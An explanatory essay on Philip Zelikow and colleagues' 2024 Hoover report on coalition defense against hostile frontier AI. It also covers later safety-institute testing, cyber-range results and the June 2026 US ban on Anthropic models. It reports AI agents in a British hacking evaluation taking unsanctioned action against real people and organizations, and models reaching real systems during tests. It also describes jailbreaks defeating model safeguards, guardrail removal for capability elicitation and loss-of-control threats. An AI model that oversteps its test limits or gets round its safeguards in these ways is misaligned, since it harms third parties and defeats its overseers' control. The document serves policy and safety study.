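# Philip Zelikow's case for coalition defense with allies against dangerous AI

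## What does the report propose, and what danger does it address?

In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Philip Zelikow, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and colleagues propose what they call coalition defense, a joint effort to protect against hostile uses of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The United States, a small group of allies and the leading AI companies would work together to find out what the most dangerous people and governments could do with such systems. They would then build protections before anyone used the systems that way. The Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, published the report in December 2024, between Donald Trump's election and his return to office.

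Zelikow is a lawyer, a former career diplomat and a historian who held a chair at the University of Virginia for twenty-five years. He worked in five presidential administrations, directed three bipartisan national commissions and led a report on the response to COVID-19. His three co-authors came from law, business and security research. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Eric Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011. Jason Matheny headed the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and had earlier led technology and national security policy at the National Security Council.

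The report came out of the Workshops on Urgent Security Choices, a program led by Zelikow that the Hoover Institution created to study decisions governments will probably face within one or two years. The authors expected a national security agenda for AI to take shape in 2025 and wanted to influence it. They tried out some of the ideas at an Aspen Strategy Group conference in July 2024, then sent drafts to officials in several governments and to leading companies. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs an international panel on the safety of advanced AI, read the draft more than once.

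### Frontier models and safety institutes in late 2024

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), released six weeks before the report, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance on public benchmarks or similar tests.

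A model's weights are the numbers that encode what it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without paying to train it. Biden's memorandum listed weights among the items that would let an outsider reproduce a model's abilities at much lower cost. Some companies keep their weights secret and sell access to their models over the internet. Others publish the weights, creating open-weights models that anyone can download, alter and run.

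Zelikow and colleagues thought Americans were too complacent about their lead in AI, and their main evidence came from open-weights models. The Chinese company Tencent had just released Hunyuan-Large, which outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on a broad range of benchmarks, and they thought the world's best open-weights model might now be Chinese. They inferred that the skill to build strong models was already widespread, and that computing power might be the only advantage Americans had left.

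The report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that reach or begin to exceed the upper limits of human ability in all or most cognitive domains. Such systems might also speed up the development of still more advanced AI.

AI safety institutes (AISIs), government offices that test AI models, were the public bodies closest to the work the report proposed. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to TIME, they wanted the technical means to judge new models for themselves. A year later, offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The American institute belonged to the Department of Commerce and could test a company's model only if the company agreed. The British office is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American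 one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In November 2024, the month before the report, the US and UK institutes published the results of their first joint test in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024). They had briefly tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards, before Anthropic released it on October 22. The model solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, slightly fewer than the 35% solved by the best comparison model. On multiple-choice questions about biological research it mostly fell well short of human experts, but it sometimes beat the experts when the American testers gave it bioinformatics software. Both institutes routinely got past the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The testers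 called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. The institutes also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December.

Zelikow and his coauthors admired the institutes as a quick response to a startling technology. They also thought that almost all of them lacked money and that the work was at an early stage.

### Why the danger goes beyond commercial products

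Speaking to the Hoover Institution early in 2025, Zelikow sorted the national security agenda for AI into three "buckets":

- military uses of AI, such as finding targets, and the rules for autonomous systems;
- the safety of private products such as large language models, which becomes a security matter once a product could help someone kill thousands of people;
- what the worst people in the world, and adversaries such as China, could do with frontier AI.

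The report leaves military uses aside because many other people work on them, and it discusses product safety at some length. Its new proposal concerns hostile frontier AI and is based on the limits of what product testing can reveal.

The institutes that tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet examined a finished model whose maker had designed it for paying customers, tried to prevent harm and given them access. A hostile state need not start from such a model. It can choose a different design and train on data that no company holds. Zelikow's example was satellite telemetry, and the report adds military, police, criminal and behavioral data and the output of many kinds of sensor. Even if every commercial model passed every safety test, a government would still know nothing about a model that a hostile state built this way.

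The companies would be unlikely to investigate on their own either. The work has little to do with their business plans and would probably lose money, and they lack governments' secret intelligence about adversaries. Zelikow and colleagues conclude that governments and companies will have to create some dangerous capabilities themselves, under guard, to learn what a defense must stop, much as vaccine researchers work with live pathogens.

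Product safety and defense still overlap, because a commercial model with its guardrails removed may be the cheapest weapon available. The report's cases of actual misuse are of this kind: the Chinese military was using Meta's Llama 3, and criminals on the dark web were sharing altered versions of Llama 2 that would write malicious code. The report gives no example of a purpose-built hostile model. When an interviewer asked what threats authoritarian states posed, Zelikow answered that "as for the great dangers, we don't know", though he named biology, cryptography and cybersecurity as fields where they might appear. The case for the new agenda is therefore an inference from what adversaries could do and would have reason to do. That is weaker evidence than an observed incident, but a state building such a model would presumably hide it, so the absence of public examples counts for less than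 it otherwise would.

### Hostile use and loss of control

The report proposes giving the US government formal responsibility for evaluating two threats. The first is hostile use, which covers biological attacks, cyberattacks and strategic surprise, when an adversary gains an unforeseen capability that changes the balance of power before others can respond. The second is loss of control of a misaligned model, when a highly capable system pursues aims its makers did not intend and they can no longer stop or correct it.

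Hostile use of AI shapes most of the report, including its discussion of the need for secret data, the choice of partners and the handling of open weights. Loss of control gets only one bullet point and a short passage on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. Zelikow and his coauthors suggest there that governments prepare a "playbook of options" and keep enough access to the most advanced models to decide whether extraordinary measures are necessary to secure them. They thought that meaningful self-improvement could begin in 2025.

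The institutes' joint test had touched on the same question. The American testers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make other machine-learning models better or faster. It scored 57% on average, against 48% for the best comparison model, on a scale where 100% matched the best human result.

Zelikow said in the interview that some leading scientists regard AGI that "goes rogue" as a very serious danger and others do not. His group, which he described as pretty well informed, was reserved because it did not know who was right. He wanted government to evaluate the threat so that it could prepare if the danger turned out to be real.

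This is a reasonable position, but the report's measures suit hostile use much better than a model escaping its developers' control. Intelligence about foreign programs is useful against a foreign state. It does little good if a model escapes inside an American or British laboratory, because governments must then watch one of their own partners. The report has part of an answer. It calls for continuing access to the leading models and notes that the Defense Production Act, a US law on private production for national defense, gives the president broad power to obtain information from companies. It does not specify what signs of trouble should lead a government to act.

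### The argument from uncertainty

Zelikow and colleagues take the prospect of AGI seriously, but they take no position on how near it is or how dangerous it would be. They add that some breakthroughs may have little or no connection to AGI or language models, and may come from systems adapted to a highly specialized task.

The authors argue from history that people who predict what a new technology will do are usually wrong, including its inventors. The companies that built the first computers expected them to have very limited uses. The authors' explanation comes from a 1996 essay by the economist Nathan Rosenberg, who observed that new technologies tend to be very primitive at first and find their eventual uses only through long improvement. Inventions also combine in ways that nobody planned, as when engineers paired lasers with glass fibers and transformed communications. AI had already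 progressed faster in image classification, software development and language than many knowledgeable observers had expected four years earlier.

If predictions are this poor, a government cannot safely base its policy on one, whether it says that AGI will arrive next year or never. Relying on the companies' predictions would not help much, since the pioneers at the frontier are often the most surprised by events. But a government can run experiments to find out how people could misuse current models, and repeat them as models improve. The report therefore concludes that governments need an independent capacity to evaluate the most dangerous risks, including risks from enemies.

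Zelikow compared the situation to the discovery of nuclear fission. Governments did not try to ban research on fission, and he thought a ban on AI research would probably be futile too. But not banning the research left the US government with a grave responsibility to be at its forefront, so that no adversary could gain a historic advantage.

The argument for a "massive public effort" depends on very high stakes and slow preparation as well as uncertainty. Many technologies have uncertain futures, and nobody proposes such an effort for each of them. On the stakes, Zelikow put AI's potential on the scale of nuclear energy or beyond. Governments in 2024 had neither the technical teams nor the infrastructure for the work, so a government that waited for proof of danger would start to build its defenses only when it already needed them. Someone who considers AI an ordinary technology could agree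 with everything in the report about failed predictions and still want a much smaller program.

Zelikow and colleagues want a presumption against publishing the weights of any frontier model that has not gone through independent evaluation, because nobody can recall a model after its release. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, had argued in July 2024 that the future of open-weights models was too unclear for government to favor either restriction or openness, and that government should keep watch and build the capacity to respond. Zelikow and colleagues also want that capacity, but they argue that the same uncertainty calls for a stricter rule where a mistake would be permanent.

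### The base camp

The report recommends that governments first build a "base camp", the minimum capacity they need to evaluate the worst dangers and prompt countermeasures. The summit in this metaphor is AGI. The report calls for massive work on the base camp in 2025 but leaves open whether, when and how governments should push themselves or companies toward the summit. It says coalition defense might require such a push, or the defenders might follow a push that others make.

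In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, urged lawmakers to fund a program like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb, to race to AGI and acquire it (*Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations*, 2024). The commission wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies.

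The commission's program would fail if another country built AGI first, or if nobody could build it. A base camp could serve its purpose in either case if governments knew what an enemy could do with the strongest available models and had defenses ready.

Schmidt later warned about the dangers of a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that if any state aggressively sought sole dominance in AI, its rivals would respond with sabotage, which could range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. Zelikow was not a co-author, and the argument does not appear in the 2024 report.

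In practice the base camp and the summit are harder to separate than the image suggests. Evaluators need models at least as capable as those an adversary could build, and in 2024 only a handful of companies seemed able to make them. Zelikow and his coauthors therefore expect certain frontier AI capabilities to become part of the defense industrial base, the private industries on which a country's defense depends. They say that governments will have an interest in these companies' profits and investment. Some of the companies are trying to build AGI for their own reasons, so a government that pays them for help with the base camp may also be helping to fund that effort.

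## How would governments and companies assess threats and build countermeasures together?

The work would begin with a public institution in charge of the most sensitive evaluations. Zelikow and colleagues call it an intermediary because its staff would work both inside and outside the leading AI companies. The staff would study the companies' models and draw on the companies' expertise, and they would have to keep each company's trade secrets from its competitors.

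The intermediary would give regulators relevant information but remain separate from them and not regulate the industry itself, partly because regulation is a national responsibility and the intermediary would serve several countries. Companies would probably also be more open with evaluators who cannot fine them. The drawback is that evaluators who found something alarming could not stop a company from releasing a model. Zelikow and his coauthors think evaluators should describe the risks and leave it to democratic governments to weigh them against the benefits.

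Zelikow and his co-authors wanted the American and British safety institutes to keep the lead. Both belonged to civilian departments, though Biden's memorandum had made the American institute a hub that could also do classified work with the security agencies. The British institute had similar links and may have been further along. Zelikow and his co-authors expected strains, because the habits of national security agencies and the laws they work under, such as the US rules on arms exports, get in the way of working with foreigners.

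### From dangerous abilities to defenses

Evaluators would start with the most advanced models available and try to make them do what an enemy could train or manipulate them to do. Specialists call this capability elicitation. It can involve removing a model's guardrails or fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on chosen data. In one of the report's examples, someone fine-tunes a model on virology publications to make it a better tutor in creating biological weapons. Elicitation shows only the minimum a model can do, so a more patient or better-funded enemy may get a dangerous result even if the evaluators don't.

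The evaluators would probably also need models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm". Zelikow and his coauthors call this a morally challenging necessity. They compare it to vaccine research, in which scientists sometimes have to develop the pathogen themselves, in costly laboratories with elaborate safeguards. Similarly, developers of software that detects AI-run attacks need examples of such attacks to build and test it.

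The comparison with vaccines explains why defenders need a sample. Vaccine researchers can usually get the virus from a patient, but evaluators have no such source for a hostile state's secret model. They would have to guess what the model looks like, and a defense built on a wrong guess might work as poorly as a flu vaccine against a strain it does not match.

Secret data would improve the guesses, because intelligence agencies may know what an adversary is building. The report suggests that evaluators may have to combine this data with the companies' expensive models or fine-tune the models on it. Either the companies would have to put their models in secure government facilities, or the government would have to share its secrets with the companies.

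Intelligence agencies would use the results to look for hostile projects abroad, since a team that has built a hostile model knows what signs such a project gives off. Engineers would use the results to build countermeasures, which Zelikow and his coauthors expect to rely on advanced AI themselves. They also call for preparedness, because some dangers will get through anyway. Their examples include cybersecurity, where AI may make less skilled hackers more productive, and biology, where the United States was still poorly prepared after COVID-19.

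### Could the work itself cause harm?

A thief could steal a model built to do harm, and a rival government that learned of it might take it for a weapon and build its own. Zelikow and his coauthors answer that governments would regulate the safety and security of this work, as they do for the most extreme biohazards. They say the work will probably need Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale from RAND researchers. This level is meant to keep a model's weights safe from the most capable state hackers. They also cite the benefit of early warning about similar work elsewhere.

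Strict security is the right answer to theft, but the RAND researchers thought Level 5 security was infeasible without significant government help. The report still called for massive work to begin in 2025. It does not say that the secure facilities must be built before the dangerous models, though that order matters a great deal.

Security against thieves also does little against a model that acts outside its test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran several models through one hacking challenge a total of 122 times, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

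The testers had deliberately provided internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet controls, began to monitor runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs tests. It was ready to resume most evaluations about two months later. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during other testers' security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. No one had trained the models in any of these incidents to do harm.

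Early warning does not solve the problem of provocation either. A model that can break into networks for a defensive study can also be used in an attack, and a rival cannot inspect a secret program to learn its purpose. The report proposes wider talks with China about AI safety but offers no way to show that the secret work is defensive.

The reply therefore justifies elicitation, provided containment is better than AISI's was in July. The abilities that evaluators draw out of a commercial model already exist, and criminals will look for them too. The reply does not yet justify building models to be hostile, because evaluators would be creating something that might not otherwise exist.

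### A British test of hacking ability

The public evidence is also best for elicitation from a commercial model. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by AISI, gives the results of the institute's hardest test of hacking ability so far. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defenses, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in.

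*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the design of Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separately administered corporate, management and research systems, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that guards individual machines. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no account on it. Its goal was to recover the scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research systems, which would give it control of them. The testers gave it nothing beyond this goal.

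| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes do not prove that a model never fails, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would still succeed twelve times in a row about once in twenty tries. But the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck. Both successful models cost about $10 to $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper because it finished sooner. Both models also did original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

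The test had important limits, most of which made the attack easier. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion. The testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation. The software also lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip a stage of the attack. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most real organizations' networks. However, AISI noted that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

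A finding like this can prompt both governments and companies to strengthen defenses. The NCSC published advice the same day, telling organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Software makers could fix the weaknesses the models found, and AISI could repeat the test with defenders present to learn what stops the attack.

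Companies can tighten their own safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set stricter limits for accounts it considers high-risk. These measures still let some requests through, and they don't cover other companies' open models. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC attributes much of the lower cost of recent attacks to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, so ordinary security work would have helped.

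Testing the strongest closed models can give defenders a head start before others catch up, though it may be short. In its 2025 tests, AISI estimated that open-weights models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months, and it later found smaller gaps.

The Zero Energy result is much less informative about models that adversaries design themselves. It shows that an enemy with a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out at least this kind of attack. It does not show whether a smaller, specialized model could do the same, what a state could achieve by training on stolen network data, or which signs would reveal such a project to defenders. Answering those questions would require the secret work that the report proposes.

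### What companies would do and what they would get

Zelikow and his coauthors saw no prospect that public institutions in democracies would match the companies' capital, workforce and knowledge. In the Hoover Institution interview, Zelikow called this a critical difference from nuclear energy, where governments did the major work and held the major capabilities. In the report, he and his coauthors called for governments to invest in national laboratories and university research to avoid helpless dependence on the companies, but they expected companies to do most of the work.

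Helping governments assess threats and build countermeasures would occupy skilled researchers, who are scarce, and each training run for the government would take computing power that a company could use for its own products. Many of these researchers are foreigners, who would have to believe that the mission protects more than one country. A company could put the security work in a separate subsidiary, but this would be expensive and hard to manage.

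The report therefore lists ten issues for governments and companies to negotiate. It suggests longer contracts than annual budgets usually allow, since companies cannot justify large investments on one year's funding. Governments might also supply capital and gain a say in how the companies handle risk. They could give the defensive work priority access to chips. The authors think speeding up building permits and power lines for a few urgent defense projects is more realistic than loosening the rules for all AI construction. Governments could also share some of their data and help protect data centers from attack.

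Liability protection would work more indirectly. The safety institutes would publish voluntary guidance on good practice. Courts could use it as a standard for deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care, so a company that followed it would be safer from lawsuits. This would also give the institutes some influence without regulatory powers. If an institute found that a product's catastrophic risks far outweighed its usefulness, the maker would face liability that the authors think could bankrupt even the biggest companies.

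In return, companies would accept public duties. Zelikow and his co-authors mention the old law of common carriers, under which railroads owed certain services to the public, but call the analogy only suggestive. They argue more firmly that a company should not use government support to gain an unfair advantage over competitors. In the past, American governments dealt with this by limiting which suppliers, customers or rivals a favored company could combine with.

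The bargain specifies the companies' benefits much more clearly than their duties, and the government may not be in a strong position to define those duties. Zelikow cites aerospace as a precedent, but by his own account that industry relied mainly on government contracts for about its first generation. AI companies raise most of their money privately, and the report concedes that government revenue probably could not replace it. A government that depends on a few such companies, and has an interest in their profits, will find it harder to judge their products independently.

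### What the Defense Production Act allows

If persuasion failed, the US government could use the Defense Production Act. The report bases the partnership on a clause in Title III of the Act, which lets the president "make provision" for moving emerging technologies quickly from commercial research to national defense. It describes this as "an authority under Title III of the Act that gives the president coercive powers", which leaves unclear whether those powers come from Title III or from the Act as a whole. The Act contains coercive powers, but Title III mainly offers incentives, such as purchases, loans and subsidies. The quoted clause does not oblige any company to take part.

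The power to compel companies comes from Title I of the Defense Production Act, which the report uses correctly in discussing chips. The president can require companies to accept defense contracts and perform them ahead of other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The authors think this could extend to taking over production from a chipmaker such as Nvidia, or pooling several companies' computing power.

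These powers are better suited to obtaining equipment than research. Title I excludes contracts of employment, so the president could order a company to provide computing time but could not order a scientist to keep working there. Most of the Act is also temporary, and when the report appeared, its main powers were due to lapse on September 30, 2025, unless Congress extended them. That makes the Act an unreliable basis for a partnership that would have to last for decades. The authors advise against relying too heavily on nationalization or "blunt coercion".

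### How much of the plan exists

The United States now has much of the intermediary the report describes. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do joint research with the companies. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, and experts from across the government can take part.

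This kind of cooperation did not need the full bargain. The announcement mentions no capital, priority for chips or limits on integration, and it describes product improvements as voluntary. Britain has also kept its institute out of regulation. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to develop good practice with companies and says that the institute does not want to impose requirements on them.

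CAISI's stated task is still to deal with industry on commercial AI systems. The announcement does not mention evaluators building models to imitate an enemy's. Other agencies may be doing so in secret, but there is no public evidence that this part of the plan is under way.

Civilian leadership in Washington has become less certain. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October 2026, the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science policy director and the National Cyber Director, according to a report by The Information summarized in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The same month, Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Carter, *Trump announces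 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Closer ties to the intelligence agencies could give evaluators the secret data they need, but could also bring in the security rules that Zelikow and his coauthors expected to obstruct work with allies.

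## Which allies would take part, and can they rely on the United States?

In the Hoover Institution interview, Zelikow called the security of frontier AI a "born multinational" problem and said governments would have to deal with it together. He expected most Americans, including people in the Trump administration, to see it as an American story.

Zelikow's evidence is the geography of the AI industry. He and his colleagues write that the supply of AI hardware outside China depends mainly on the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. Data centers need enormous amounts of electricity in a few places, such as Virginia and Texas, and some governments were already limiting grid access in 2024, so companies were looking for sites abroad. They also raise money, run networks and recruit researchers internationally.

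Dependence on foreign chips or electricity is a reason for trade agreements more than for shared secrets. The Netherlands, for example, can sell chipmaking machines without learning what evaluators found in a dangerous model. The need for foreign expertise is a better reason to share secrets. If secrecy rules exclude foreigners, a company cannot put some of its best people on the work, and a purely American mission may not attract them anyway. Britain also had expertise to offer, and Zelikow described its safety institute as the first and best funded.

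### Three circles of cooperation

Zelikow and his coauthors proposed that a small group of countries do the secret work of assessing threats and building countermeasures. They would start with the American and British institutes, which already worked together under a memorandum of understanding, and then add countries that were "ready, willing, and able". They thought the hardest choice of 2025 might be whether to approach other allies about joining. They didn't name candidates or say how to judge readiness, but they remarked that only a few governments might be able to protect sensitive data centers.

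Zelikow and his coauthors advise against automatically basing the coalition's membership on the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance grew out of the Second World War to collect signals intelligence (intercepted communications), and a country's value for that work is a poor guide to what it could add to AI defense. They would still draw on the alliance's experience of building trust and running security and counterintelligence across borders.

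Partly for the coalition's sake, they also accepted the American and British governments' decision to let civilian institutes lead. Civilian institutes have to consider more than defense, and the authors thought this might help keep political support in the member countries.

The next circle would include the countries that produce advanced AI or supply what it needs. Zelikow and his coauthors take the idea from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to help other countries with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up military uses. In the AI version, which Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2024 as "Chips for Peace", the leading producers would share the benefits of safe AI systems with other members, which would regulate AI at home to reduce risks to public safety and global security. If a country broke the agreement, suppliers could withhold key hardware or restrict its use of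 cloud computing. In a variation, the companies would share the benefits in exchange for government support in a push toward AGI.

The authors endorsed neither version. They thought it was too early to choose, because governments had not yet worked out their relations with the companies that controlled the technology.

China could join this circle if it created an AI safety institute. Zelikow said in the interview that the United States could talk to China about a suppliers' group and general AI safety, but could not include it in the group that studies the most dangerous capabilities. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes both military allies and countries outside their alliance. If the allies kept their sensitive research in a separate defense group, they could more easily invite China to wider meetings of safety institutes. Enforcement is a harder problem because Washington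 was already restricting chip exports to China, and the report does not explain why China would help run a system that relies on the same restrictions.

The broadest cooperation would be scientific. Thirty countries, including China, belonged to the panel Bengio chaired, which modeled its reports on AI safety on those of the UN's climate panel. Zelikow and his coauthors valued this work but feared that moving it fully into the United Nations would slow it and expose it to political pressure. They suggested a partnership with the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, or a secretariat within the network of safety institutes. China belonged to neither, so keeping it involved would require a special arrangement.

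### The wider circles in 2026

Parts of the outer circles now exist, but the allies still lack a suppliers' group with common rules. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, written after the events of June 2026, found no shared allied framework to match America's own controls on critical technology. The older export control groups decide by consensus and update their lists too slowly for AI. Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains, fills part of this gap, and the article suggests that a future transatlantic working group could draw on it.

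At the G7 summit in France that month, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked for a US-led coalition with binding safety standards. The coalition would give members structured access to advanced models and use chip controls to exclude adversaries. It resembles the suppliers' group in the 2024 report, except that it would presumably exclude China.

The network of safety institutes formed in 2024 depends heavily on American companies. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that Washington could see a British-led network with early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The United Nations planned to present a new scientific report on the state of AI at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, according to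 Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

### What happened when allies shared nuclear secrets

Zelikow and his coauthors compare the choice of partners to the debate over sharing nuclear weapons knowledge between 1942 and 1963. Nuclear cooperation, like AI cooperation, began with close work between the Americans and the British. That relationship broke down and later recovered. After Britain, the most important questions concerned France and West Germany. The Eisenhower administration moved toward more sharing, but the Kennedy administration retreated from it. Those decisions, along with choices made in West Germany and Japan, led toward the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

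Zelikow and his coauthors conclude that it is best to keep and expand the US-British partnership, given today's companies, workforces and distribution of scientists. They do not draw a general rule for or against sharing from this history.

They mention the breakdown in nuclear cooperation in only one sentence, but it matters for any country deciding whether to join. Britain gave its early nuclear research to the United States during the Second World War. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which ended cooperation with every foreign country, including Britain. Full cooperation resumed only after Britain showed that it could build its own bomb, according to The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*. Britain tested that bomb in 1952 and signed a new agreement with the United States in 1958. An ally could reasonably conclude that it should keep some independent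 capability in case the United States withdraws again.

### The ban of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

Researchers at Amazon then got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the US Treasury secretary. About a day later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it needed a license to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut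 both models down for everyone.

The order made no exception for the other Five Eyes countries. The Economist reported that many allies had spent months arranging access to Mythos for government departments, banks and companies, and that they lost it overnight. The British AI Security Institute also lost access. It had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

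On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of American organizations. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. Access to Mythos for Glasswing's foreign partners was still under discussion, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

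### Was the ban a reasonable security measure?

The administration feared, with some reason, that Chinese, Russian or other foreign military and intelligence agencies would misuse the models. Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Unauthorized people had also reportedly gained access to restricted models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw in Fable or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

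Anthropic does not mention a refusal in its public account. The company said several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this dispute. (It has also announced that Cuéllar, a co-author of the 2024 report, will join it as chief global affairs officer.) But Katie Moussouris, an expert on software vulnerabilities who reviewed Amazon's paper, also thought the techniques mainly helped defenders.

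Even if the flaw was serious, restricting access by nationality was a poor way to contain it. An American criminal could use the same bypass, and foreign hackers can buy American identities on the black market. The British institute was one of the organizations best able to investigate the problem. Fear of hostile use can justify restricting a model, but it does not explain why the government did not exempt allied testers.

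The Economist suggested that the government's main target may have been Anthropic and that the effect on foreigners was incidental. The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply chain risk after it sought limits on military use of its models. If this explanation is right, the order was not a considered policy toward allies, and they could lose access again because of a dispute that didn't involve them.

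Foreign politicians responded by questioning their countries' dependence on American AI. Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada reportedly warned other G7 leaders about this dependence, and some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* pointed to a presidential memorandum, issued a week before the ban, that instructed US security agencies to make sure no company could disable an AI system they relied on. The government had now forced a company to do that to US allies. RUSI, a British defense research institute, reported in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that a group of companies in Britain, including the arms maker BAE Systems, had announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

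### British testing after the ban

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Mythos 5 again by July, when the model took part in the incident described in the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to the institute. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organizations had received it in advance, and that no company had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public reason. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist to please the Trump administration.

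The British government replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic's reported decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 could have been an isolated one.

That explanation became less likely later in the month. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold three new models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report summarized by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Britain had tested GPT-6 Astra earlier, which is consistent with such a policy only if American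 testers had finished with it first.

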